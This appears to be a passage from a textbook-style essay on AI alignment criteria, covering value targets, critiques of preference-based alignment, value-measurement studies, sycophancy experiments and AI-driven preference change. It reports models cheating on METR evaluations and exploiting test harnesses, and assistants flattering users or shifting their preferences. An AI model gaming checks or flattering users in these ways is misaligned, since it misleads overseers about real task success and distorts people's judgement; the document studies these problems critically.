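It can also be unclear whether the system did the task, though everything so far assumes that we can tell. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

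The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all of them. A cheating run that passes the automatic check is a success if success means passing the check, but a failure if it means doing the task as the designers intended. This is the difference between the training reward and the intended reward, here in a test of ability. METR did not regard the figures as robust, so none of them can be taken as a precise measurement.

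Elsewhere, AI systems have also exploited visible test cases or the software that runs an evaluation instead of doing the work. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that such reports come from particular tasks and set-ups and do not show how often models cheat in general. The gap between METR's estimates is more informative for judging alignment than any single estimate, because it means that cheating was common enough, or concentrated enough in the long tasks, to change the result completely.

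## Agreement with human values as the criterion

The main attraction of agreement with human values as a criterion is that the flattering adviser fails it, however highly Ruth rates the adviser. But it is hard to say what the system has to agree with. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another, stated or shown in a choice. A *value* is something a person or group thinks worth pursuing or respecting. Ruth values fairness but prefers the adviser that helps her to be unfair, so a system cannot agree with both her value and her preference.

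### Six things a system could agree with

Suppose Ruth tells her adviser to write to Daniel's manager and list every deadline he has missed this year. There are five. She wants the manager to take Daniel off the project he shares with her. Whenever the adviser has offered her two drafts about him, she has picked the harsher one. She has forgotten that he missed two of the deadlines because she sent him her figures late. The manager dislikes complaints and will decide on Ruth's promotion next month.

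*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. Each would have the adviser do something different:

| Target | The system does... | The adviser... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | lists five dates and nothing else |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | adds what each delay cost and asks the manager to move Daniel |
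| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | writes the harshest version |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | reminds Ruth about her figures and drops two of the dates |
| Interests | what is good for the person | tells her to send nothing before the promotion decision |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the person or society sees it | suggests hearing Daniel's side first, and includes Ruth's part in any email |

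Instructions fail when a system takes them too literally. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles for ever, scoring well but never finishing the race. Following the user's intentions avoids this problem, but the user can intend something unfair. Revealed preferences are an even worse guide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. People form adaptive preferences by getting used to what they can have, so someone who has given up hope of fair treatment at work may stop wanting it.

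Informed preferences are free of factual mistakes, but researchers can only identify these preferences by correcting the choices they observe, which requires a standard of what a rational person would choose. Interests raise a similar problem, since someone other than Ruth may end up deciding what is good for her.

Gabriel prefers a principle-based approach that combines several of these targets. One complaint about his account is that it leaves "values" too vague to work with. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Fairness is one of Ruth's values if she uses it to choose between two emails, and not just because it makes her look good. Researchers can then ask her questions about choices she based on fairness. She can answer these more easily than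 a question about her values in general.

Gabriel argues that a system can't learn the right target just by observing people, because facts about what people choose or believe don't determine what anyone ought to do, and people can be mistaken. Developers would still have to decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out people who behave badly. He also doubts that developers can solve the technical problem first and add any values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it fits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism, better than it fits rights, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would increase the total.

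### Four assumptions about preferences

In practice most methods aim at preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach *preferentist* and divide it into four theses:

- *About behaviour*: people act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- *About rationality*: a rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
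- *About one person*: an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- *About many people*: an AI system is aligned with several people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Someone could accept one of these and reject the others, but most methods assume at least two.

The thesis about behaviour usually takes the form of *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability that a person chooses $c$ is

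$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big).$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. With $\beta = 0.1$, an option that leads by two points has a 55% chance of being chosen instead of 88%. In this model, people's mistakes are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people react differently to the same option when someone describes it as a loss. A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, so preferences are not basic. Two managers may both rank Daniel last for promotion, one because he is late and the other because he is disabled. A system that has only the rankings lacks the managers' reasons, which matter most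 here.

The usual argument for the thesis about rationality is that anyone who violates expected utility theory can be led into a loss. Suppose an agent prefers a flat with a balcony to the same flat without one, but cannot rank either against a house. It might swap the flat with a balcony for the house, then the house for the flat without a balcony, and end up worse off although no single swap looked bad. But it can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. So an agent can leave some options unranked without being open to exploitation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. They add that expected utility theory does not restrict which preferences are acceptable, so even a plan to ruin someone satisfies it if the plan is consistent.

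They object that the thesis about one person treats preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and of other people. If Ruth wants to hurt Daniel on Monday and make up with him on Thursday, the thesis does not settle which preference the adviser should satisfy. They also object to the thesis about many people, arguing that combined preferences may not reflect anyone's welfare or what is morally acceptable, that optimising them is computationally intractable, and that people would have an incentive to misreport what they want.

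### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards. An AI that advises on office quarrels would have to meet the standards of a good adviser, which might include honesty, discretion and leaving decisions to the client. One that marks exams would have different standards. There would be many systems, each with its own agreed norms, so nobody would need to align one system with the preferences of all humanity.

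Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply that most of the objections concern crude preferences, which developers don't have to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function could encode any of Gabriel's six targets with small changes, depending on how developers learn it. It concedes that rewards may not be the best way to encode norms, but argues that they can still express any behaviour we want if they can depend on more than the current state. Ruth can prefer that her adviser be fair, and can limit that preference to work. The proposal about roles also needs preferences, because the only way to find out which norms people accept is to ask them and somehow combine their answers.

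The point about what rewards can express seems right, but anyone who makes it gives up much of the original position. If only Ruth's informed preferences count, or only her preferences about norms, somebody has chosen which preferences to count, and not by satisfying her preferences. The point about combining answers is a more serious problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who need a procedure for cases where people disagree about a role. Their best defence is that people may agree on norms more often than on outcomes. Ruth and Daniel disagree about who should keep the project, but both could accept that an adviser should not invent accusations. Whether this holds for most roles is an empirical question, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to settle. They describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda.

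Critics of using preferences to stand in for values have stronger evidence for their claims about what researchers currently do. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment to find out what each took values to be. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The team selected influential papers and started from Zhi-Xuan's critique, so this is not a neutral sample of the field, but McKinlay and colleagues found much the same about definitions of alignment in the 172 papers they reviewed. A claim that a method improves "value alignment" may therefore mean only that people chose its answers more often, or that an AI model did, since developers increasingly use models as judges. Ahmed and colleagues worry that this removes one way for people to contest the values that go into a system.

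### When there is no ranking to agree with

Replacing preferences with a list of values does not settle what to do when the values conflict. *Beyond Preferences: Learning Alignment Principles Grounded in Human Reasons and Values* (2026) lists ten principles for an assistant, produced by a method called SACAI. They include being friendly and kind, being accurate, and acting impartially. The list has no rule for cases where the accurate answer is unkind.

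The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some such cases have no correct answer for a better theory or more data to reveal. Suppose the Ruth in our example has decided to put things right with Daniel. She can apologise in private, which would spare him embarrassment, or correct the record in front of the team, which would restore his reputation. Neither option seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would decide the matter, as an extra penny would decide between two identical coins. But if Ruth learns that she could have the private talk today instead of tomorrow, which is slightly better, she may still find the choice just as hard. Yet she can compare the options, since both are clearly better than doing nothing.

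In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes such options as *on a par*, meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Ordinary utility numbers cannot represent this. If $u(\text{private}) = u(\text{public})$, then any improvement to the private option makes $u(\text{private, today}) > u(\text{public})$. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports her view that most AI systems rest on a "trichotomy assumption", which says that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

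An obvious objection is that Ruth just doesn't know which option is better. Chang rejects that explanation, but it is hard to rule out by observation, because someone who hasn't yet worked out how the options rank behaves much like someone for whom they have no ranking. A reward model can't distinguish the two cases either, because in both the choices would split about evenly and the model would give the options nearly equal rewards.

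If Chang is right, an adviser that announces the private apology as the better choice has made a mistake, even though it contradicts none of Ruth's rankings. It should recognise the hard choice and leave it to her. Chang also thinks that something would be lost if the adviser decided for her. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang holds that people can *commit* to one option in a hard choice and so make it more valuable. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend a life with, although Tom and Dick were on a par with him before. On this view, what people do in hard choices determines what they value later, so the values a system should agree with may not exist until the person has chosen.

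Agreement can still serve as a criterion when options are on a par. A developer could give each option a range instead of a number, which is one of the alternatives that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. For example, the private apology might have the range 6 to 8, the public correction 5 to 9, and doing nothing 1 to 2. If the system ranks two options only when their ranges do not overlap, it would reject doing nothing and leave the other two unranked. They would remain unranked even if the private apology improved to 6.1 to 8.1. A system can disagree with Ruth's values either by recommending the wrong option or by ranking options that she does not rank.

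### Whose values count

Gabriel mostly considers one person with one agent, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), too, notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator. The case changes when the firm buys one adviser for everybody. Ruth, Daniel and their manager have to decide what it should do when someone complains to it about a colleague. It could keep the complaint confidential, share it with the colleague, or report it to the manager. They rank these as follows:

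| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Confidential | Share | Report |
| Daniel | Share | Report | Confidential |
| Manager | Report | Confidential | Share |

Ruth and the manager prefer confidentiality to sharing, so confidentiality wins that vote two to one. Ruth and Daniel prefer sharing to reporting, and Daniel and the manager prefer reporting to confidentiality. The majority ranking is therefore circular, although each person's own ranking is consistent. Whichever policy the firm picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

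This does not show up in a reward model. Suppose a developer collects the same number of votes from each person on each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. Every policy wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same reward. The model then represents the group as indifferent, even though nobody in it is indifferent. Adding up scores also produces a tie, because 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third give each policy a total of 3. If people may pick their own numbers, Ruth can make confidentiality win by scoring it at 10, which is the incentive to misreport that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

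Groups often have a clear majority ranking with no cycles. But a developer who assumes that every group has a single ranking will learn one even when the group has none.

*Pluralistic* approaches are meant to avoid relying on a single ranking. An assistant can set out the range of reasonable answers, let each user or community adjust it, or give each answer about as often as people in the population would. These approaches work well when people don't have to share the result, as when Ruth wants a blunt adviser and Daniel wants a gentle one. They help less with the rule on complaints, because Ruth's choice of confidentiality also determines what Daniel may know, and reporting a random third of all complaints would satisfy no one.

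Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose the principles behind shared rules. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without first establishing which beliefs are true. Our three colleagues might all accept a policy of keeping complaints confidential unless somebody is in danger, even though none of them ranked it first.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that the methods developers use now do not provide such a process. They examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. They conclude that where reasonable people disagree, all three methods give too little reason to think a controversial output is right and too little political legitimacy for imposing it. These failings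 are separate, because a fair vote could make a rule legitimate without making it correct.

People may also want AI systems to behave differently from people. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) starts from studies in which people sometimes judged a human and an AI differently for the same act. Daniel might forgive a friend of Ruth's for taking her side but object to an AI adviser that did the same. In that case, copying how good people act would not be enough for an AI to agree with human values, even if everyone agreed on who the good people were.

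### Giving a model a questionnaire

To measure agreement, researchers often give a model survey questions that were written for people and compare its answers with theirs. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 earlier studies of this type and tests how far the method can be trusted. He took 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values and beliefs, and put them to four fairly small models in English, German and Czech. He compared the answers with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia and Germany, with Iran and China as culturally distant checks. (His abstract counts five countries, but the comparison covers six.)

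He also varied two settings that other studies often fix without much discussion. The first was whether a model gave a number straight away or wrote out its reasons first. The second was whether it always produced the most probable next token (*greedy decoding*) or drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat assistants normally do.

To compare average answers, he rescaled every answer to between 0 and 1 and averaged the squared differences. On this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair, by 0.069. When the model Mistral gave reasons and sampled at random, it differed from Americans by 0.022, which is within the range for two Western countries. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompt produced a difference of 0.188, more than twice that between Germans and Iranians. A researcher could therefore report either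 number as Mistral's agreement with American values, depending on the decoding method.

Average answers can also match for the wrong reason. Suppose half of a population answers yes to both of two questions about religion and the other half answers no to both. A model that tosses a coin for each question has exactly the right averages, but it has missed the fact that the two answers go together. Libovický therefore calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated runs for the model. This gives two tables of correlations, $C_{\text{human}}$ and $C_{\text{model}}$, and his *self-correlation distance* is the overall size of the difference between them:

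$$d = \lVert C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{human}} \rVert_F.$$

The subscript marks the Frobenius norm, which is computed from the squares of all the entries. The distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people, so every model in every set-up was further from people than any two of the populations were from each other. The distance was 1.62 in the set-up where Mistral came closest to American averages. Mistral's answers there were too consistent with one another, as though all the answers in a run came from a single stereotype.

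The large change under greedy decoding is a measurement error. Greedy decoding records one likely answer from a model that would give many, and Libovický found that the averages settle only after about 100 random samples, whereas most earlier studies took between one and ten. The effect of writing reasons first is harder to interpret. It brought Mistral closer to Americans (from 0.041 to 0.022 with random sampling) and moved another model, EuroLLM, further away (from 0.059 to 0.125). One format may measure the model's values better, or the model may have no settled answer until it starts writing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

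The excessive neatness appeared in different set-ups, so changing the prompt is unlikely to remove it. This is a strong reason not to use these models as stand-ins for a population, but a weaker objection to using them as assistants, since we don't expect a human adviser to hold American opinions in the right proportions. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the figures do not describe today's leading systems, though researchers who test those with a few greedy answers run into the same problem. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, repeats a warning from Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural alignment.

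### Stated values and chosen actions

Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only what a model writes about values. Libovický acknowledges that a model is not guaranteed to follow the same values in other tasks. Psychologists have long studied a *value-action gap* in people, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) looked for one in language models.

"Mind the Value-Action Gap" compares the values language models state with the actions they choose. It combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to get 132 settings, and pairs each setting with each of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list. For every pair, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90. Seven models then rated how far they agreed with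 each value in a given setting and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, disagreed with "social power" in the setting of health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it.

The headline figures look bad. The team scored consistency with the F1 statistic, where 1 is perfect, and the models' averages ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But the two tasks disagreed on only 14% to 19% of items. Both sets of figures are correct. F1 here ignores the items on which the model endorsed the value in both tasks, and these were the great majority:

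$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{rejected in both}}{2 \times \text{rejected in both} + \text{mismatches}}.$$

For 100 items with 15 mismatches, $F_1$ is 30/45, or 0.67, if the model rejects the value in both tasks 15 times, but 10/25, or 0.40, if it does so only 5 times. A model that rarely rejects any value will therefore almost automatically get a low score. Shen, Clark and Mitra note this imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

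In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected the value but chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing the value but choosing the action that went against it. This imbalance suggests that a model uses the rating scale and the choice of actions differently, which is a problem with the instrument. Some of the actions are also too extreme. For example, one model endorsed loyalty in the setting of religion in the United States, then chose to criticise members of its group in public. The alternative was to show them unwavering support, which even a loyal person might well refuse to do.

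Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the instrument directly on 24 models. To measure stated values, they asked each model to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness against privacy, and ranked the values by how often the model chose them. To measure acted values, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which two courses of action served different values, and ranked the values again. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

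When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between their stated values and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely from model to model and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the questions about stated values, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. The models were the same throughout, so a report on whether a model acts on its stated values means little unless it lists the permitted answers.

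Across 16 models with a known capability score, more capable models were more consistent when only the stated task allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no clear relation when both tasks forced a choice.

Part of this comes from the scoring. Leaving out neutral answers keeps only the firm comparisons, which naturally match behaviour better. When a model answers "depends" to nearly every dilemma, too few choices remain to rank 16 values. But neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of a model's answers in the stated task, so the forced-choice rankings contain many preferences that the models would not otherwise have expressed. This is some evidence that there was no stable order to measure. A sensible person would also say "it depends" about truthfulness against privacy in the abstract, so the lack of a stable order isn't necessarily a defect. If Chang is right,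 "it depends" may also be what they should say about some fully described cases.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This often made the two rankings less alike, and consistently did so for the Claude models. If a firm ranking had already been guiding the models' choices, reminding them of it should have done little harm.

Both studies measure whether a model's answers about values predict how it acts. If they don't, we can't learn much from a questionnaire about whether the model agrees with human values. Neither study measures that agreement itself, because a model could act on its stated values every time and still have terrible ones.

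### Asking the people it serves

Users can judge what a system does for them, so their ratings avoid the gap between a model's statements and its behavior. But flattery may distort those ratings. Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026.

They first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

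Besides the live chats about people's own conflicts, two experiments used invented situations based on forum posts. Participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Compared with those who read the critical reply, those who read the supportive one felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. Across all three experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies roughly 9% to 15% higher.

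The invented situations give clearer evidence than the live chats that flattery harms judgement. The crowd had already decided who was at fault in the invented situations, so people who felt more in the right were mistaken by that standard. In the live chats nobody knew who was at fault, and some users may have been right to feel better about what they had done.

It is less clear how much of the difference in ratings comes from a taste for flattery. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have rated it lower because they dislike being scolded. The researchers had no neutral condition, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as support. The 9% difference in the live chats is therefore between approval and disapproval, and doesn't measure how much more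 highly people rate flattery than a balanced answer.

Ruth does value fairness, and people in these experiments may have valued it too, but the measure failed because a quality rating records how an answer strikes someone at the time. (Months of flattery might also change what she values, which is a different problem.) Asking about values directly would not obviously help, because participants also rated the flattering model 6% to 9% higher on moral trust, meaning belief in its integrity, and often called it "fair" or "objective".

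Telling people where the advice came from did not help either. In one experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told a person had, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

Better evidence would have to come from people the system is not flattering. Cheng and colleagues used the forum's verdicts for this, and found similar results with paid crowdworkers' judgements. Daniel is the natural person to ask about Ruth's adviser. He would notice unfairness that Ruth misses, but he has his own interest in the quarrel, so his rating could not simply replace hers.

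## When the AI changes what people want

Suppose that six months with the flattering adviser change Ruth. She valued being fair to Daniel at the start, but now she thinks fairness at work is for the naive, and she wants an adviser who takes her side. The adviser still earns top marks, so it passes on reward, and it now passes on agreement with her values too. Yet it behaves exactly as it did in the first month, when it failed on agreement.

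Her case illustrates an argument that applies to both criteria:

1. People's preferences change.
2. The AI's conduct is one of the causes.
3. Reward and agreement both need a yardstick that the AI does not move.

If all of this is true, a good result on either criterion may only mean that the yardstick has moved.

### Do preferences change, and does AI change them?

Preferences change, but some change much more easily than others. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (lasting commitments about who one is) and values. They cite other people's studies as evidence that all four change. For example, people plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. Hunger changes how impatient people are. Values differ between generations, depending partly on how economically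 secure people were when young.

The quick changes here are mostly in wants, while values shift over years or decades. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold for a reward model trained on this month's ratings than for a criterion that appeals to Ruth's values. An apparent change of values can also be a change of belief. Ruth may turn against Daniel because she now thinks he lied to her, even though she cares about fairness as much as before.

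Even if AI had no influence on people, a fixed alignment target would go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system strongly aligned to people's past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as they and their society change. Developers can deal with that by collecting new ratings and retraining, but this works less well if the system has already changed the people who give the ratings.

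The evidence of influence is strong for some effects and thin for others. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result establishes a lasting change in values, and the second can't be attributed to the ranking algorithm alone, because losing access to Facebook also removes friends' posts and advertising. In the flattery experiments, a single conversation with a chat assistant could change people's judgement, making them feel more in the right.

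An adviser might also change preferences indirectly. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference had been weak or uncertain. If Ruth is unsure and the adviser gets her to send one harsh email, she may like harshness more afterwards. There is good evidence that AI systems affect people's judgments and choices. It is plausible that months with an assistant also change what people value, but this is largely unmeasured.

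### A decision process with changing preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues give the problem a precise form, which helps in testing the third premise. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world outside the person.
- $\Theta$, the possible preference parameters. Each $\theta$ in this set stands for a state of mind that affects how the person evaluates things.
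- $A$, the actions open to the AI.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state and next $\theta$, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, a separate reward function for each $\theta$.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function, so each step has one score. Here each step has one score for each $\theta$, and the AI's action can affect which $\theta$ comes next. Carroll and colleagues take $R_\theta$ to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from a person in state of mind $\theta$. $R_\theta$ can therefore reflect moods, mistaken beliefs and biases as well as values.

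In an invented example, a system has ten steps. It can recommend novels at every step, which score 5 a step by the person's original taste and 2 by a new taste. Or it can use the first step to change the person's taste to the new one, which scores 0, and then offer clips for the other nine. The clips score 10 a step by the new taste and 1 by the original.

| Taste used for scoring | Novels throughout | Change the taste, then clips |
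|---|---|---|
| The taste held at each moment | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 |
| The first taste | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| The new taste | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 |

Each path is better when judged by the taste it leaves the person with. So asking people afterwards whether they are happy with what the system did is not a neutral check. Someone who now watches clips will approve of the clips, but would have approved of the novels if they had kept reading them. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every $\theta$ the person could come to have.

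The comparison of 90 with 50 also depends on adding up points scored under different tastes. Suppose we halve all the scores under the new taste, so that a clip gets 5 and a novel gets 1. The ranking under the new taste stays the same, but the clips now total 45 by the taste held at each moment, less than the novels' 50. We can trust the original totals only if a point means the same before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

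### Does the yardstick have to stay still?

If the designer treats the person's taste as part of the state, one reward function could cover both tastes, much as a record of Monday's tone let one function cover both of Ruth's weekly conversations. The designer still has to decide which taste to use when scoring a step on which clips replace novels. The most natural choice is the taste the person holds at that moment, but that rewards the system for changing the person's taste.

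Once the designer has decided, an ordinary reward function over the full history can express that choice, so reward does not strictly need a fixed standard. Agreement doesn't need one either, since we could define it as agreement with whatever the person values at each moment. The third premise, as I stated it above, would also count against teachers and therapists, whose work is to change people.

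The argument requires only the weaker premise that a system should not be able to improve its result by changing people in ways we have good reason to reject. The hard part is identifying those ways.

In this example, making the system plan less far ahead avoids the problem only if it plans a very short way ahead. Over $H$ steps, judged by the taste held at each moment, the clips total $10(H-1)$ and the novels total $5H$. The totals are equal at two steps, and the clips score higher from three steps on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the person can be better satisfied on average after the change than without it, a system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will bring about the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

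However, short planning horizons encourage other kinds of influence, so no horizon is safe in general. For example, clickbait gets a high score now but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because only longer planning can take that distrust into account.

### Eight ways to choose the yardstick

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment that differ on which preferences should count. The table applies them to the novels and clips, assuming that these are the only two policies besides doing nothing and that the person's taste would not change without the system.

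| Notion | What does the scoring | Choice here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste held at each step | Clips | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The taste held at the end | Clips | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The taste held at the start | Novels | Can lock in a bad starting point |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the person would have had without the system | Novels | Gives up on improving those tastes, and can still allow bad influence |
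| Constrained real-time reward | The taste held at each step, with a ban on altering how tastes develop | Novels | May leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The current taste, one step ahead | Novels | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | A taste that somebody declares correct | Depends on that taste | Somebody has to declare it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste, compared with doing nothing | Depends on what "nothing" is | Often permits only inaction |

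Carroll and colleagues compare training InstructGPT to optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The comparison is loose and depends on simplifying assumptions, but it would explain why such training can encourage flattery.

Initial reward gives a sensible answer here only because the person started with novels. If they had started with clips, it would have favored keeping them there. It also does not reliably prevent the system from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The best policy according to his initial ambition is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although every step scores −10 by his later preferences. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because he would have kept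 his ambition without the system.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most careful of the eight. It accepts a policy only if the policy does at least as well as inaction by every $\theta$ (the "unambiguous desirability" in its name) and no other policy that meets this condition is better by one $\theta$ and at least as good by the rest. If doing nothing scores 0 by both tastes, the novels meet the first condition with 50 and 20, and the clips meet it with 9 and 90. Neither beats the other by both tastes, so ParetoUD accepts both. But if the person would have read novels anyway, scoring 40 by the first taste and 16 by the new one, the clips fail because 9 is less than 40. The result depends on what would have happened without the system, which is hard to know for an assistant that millions of people already use.

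Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion they compared either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny, and they present them as proofs that failures exist. They also decided for themselves which outcomes count as undesirable. So we can't tell from the comparison how often a given notion would fail in practice, and one could work well in a narrow setting such as a language course.

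Their best argument against a general formula compares two other cases. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he rejects beforehand and welcomes afterwards. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but she does want them once she has exercised. Many people would side with Bob's earlier view and Diana's later one. But the two cases have the same structure and the same numbers, so any formula that uses only these will give the same answer for both.

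One could object that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether anyone deceived Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could include every relevant fact. Still, if deception explains the difference, we should judge how a preference changed as well as how satisfied the person ends up.

### When users approve

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The team includes researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

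A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI confirms or supplies beliefs that may be false.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements over to the AI.
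- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale. These figures are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false positives can change the estimate a lot.

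To gauge users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the set's average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed signs that the user had actually adopted the AI's value judgements or acted on its advice against their own values, but above average when it showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

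The low ratings are less informative than they look, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier searched for. People who say they regret following advice will naturally tend to rate it badly. The exception for false beliefs makes sense for a similar reason: someone who has come to believe something false doesn't know that it is false, and so has nothing to regret. Ratings therefore give the least warning where the influence has worked best. (Some of these conversations involved delusions.)

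This resembles the novels and clips, where the person's approval came from a taste the system had produced. But it is not direct evidence that Claude changed anyone's preferences, because Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations and had no measure of what users valued before or after. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply.

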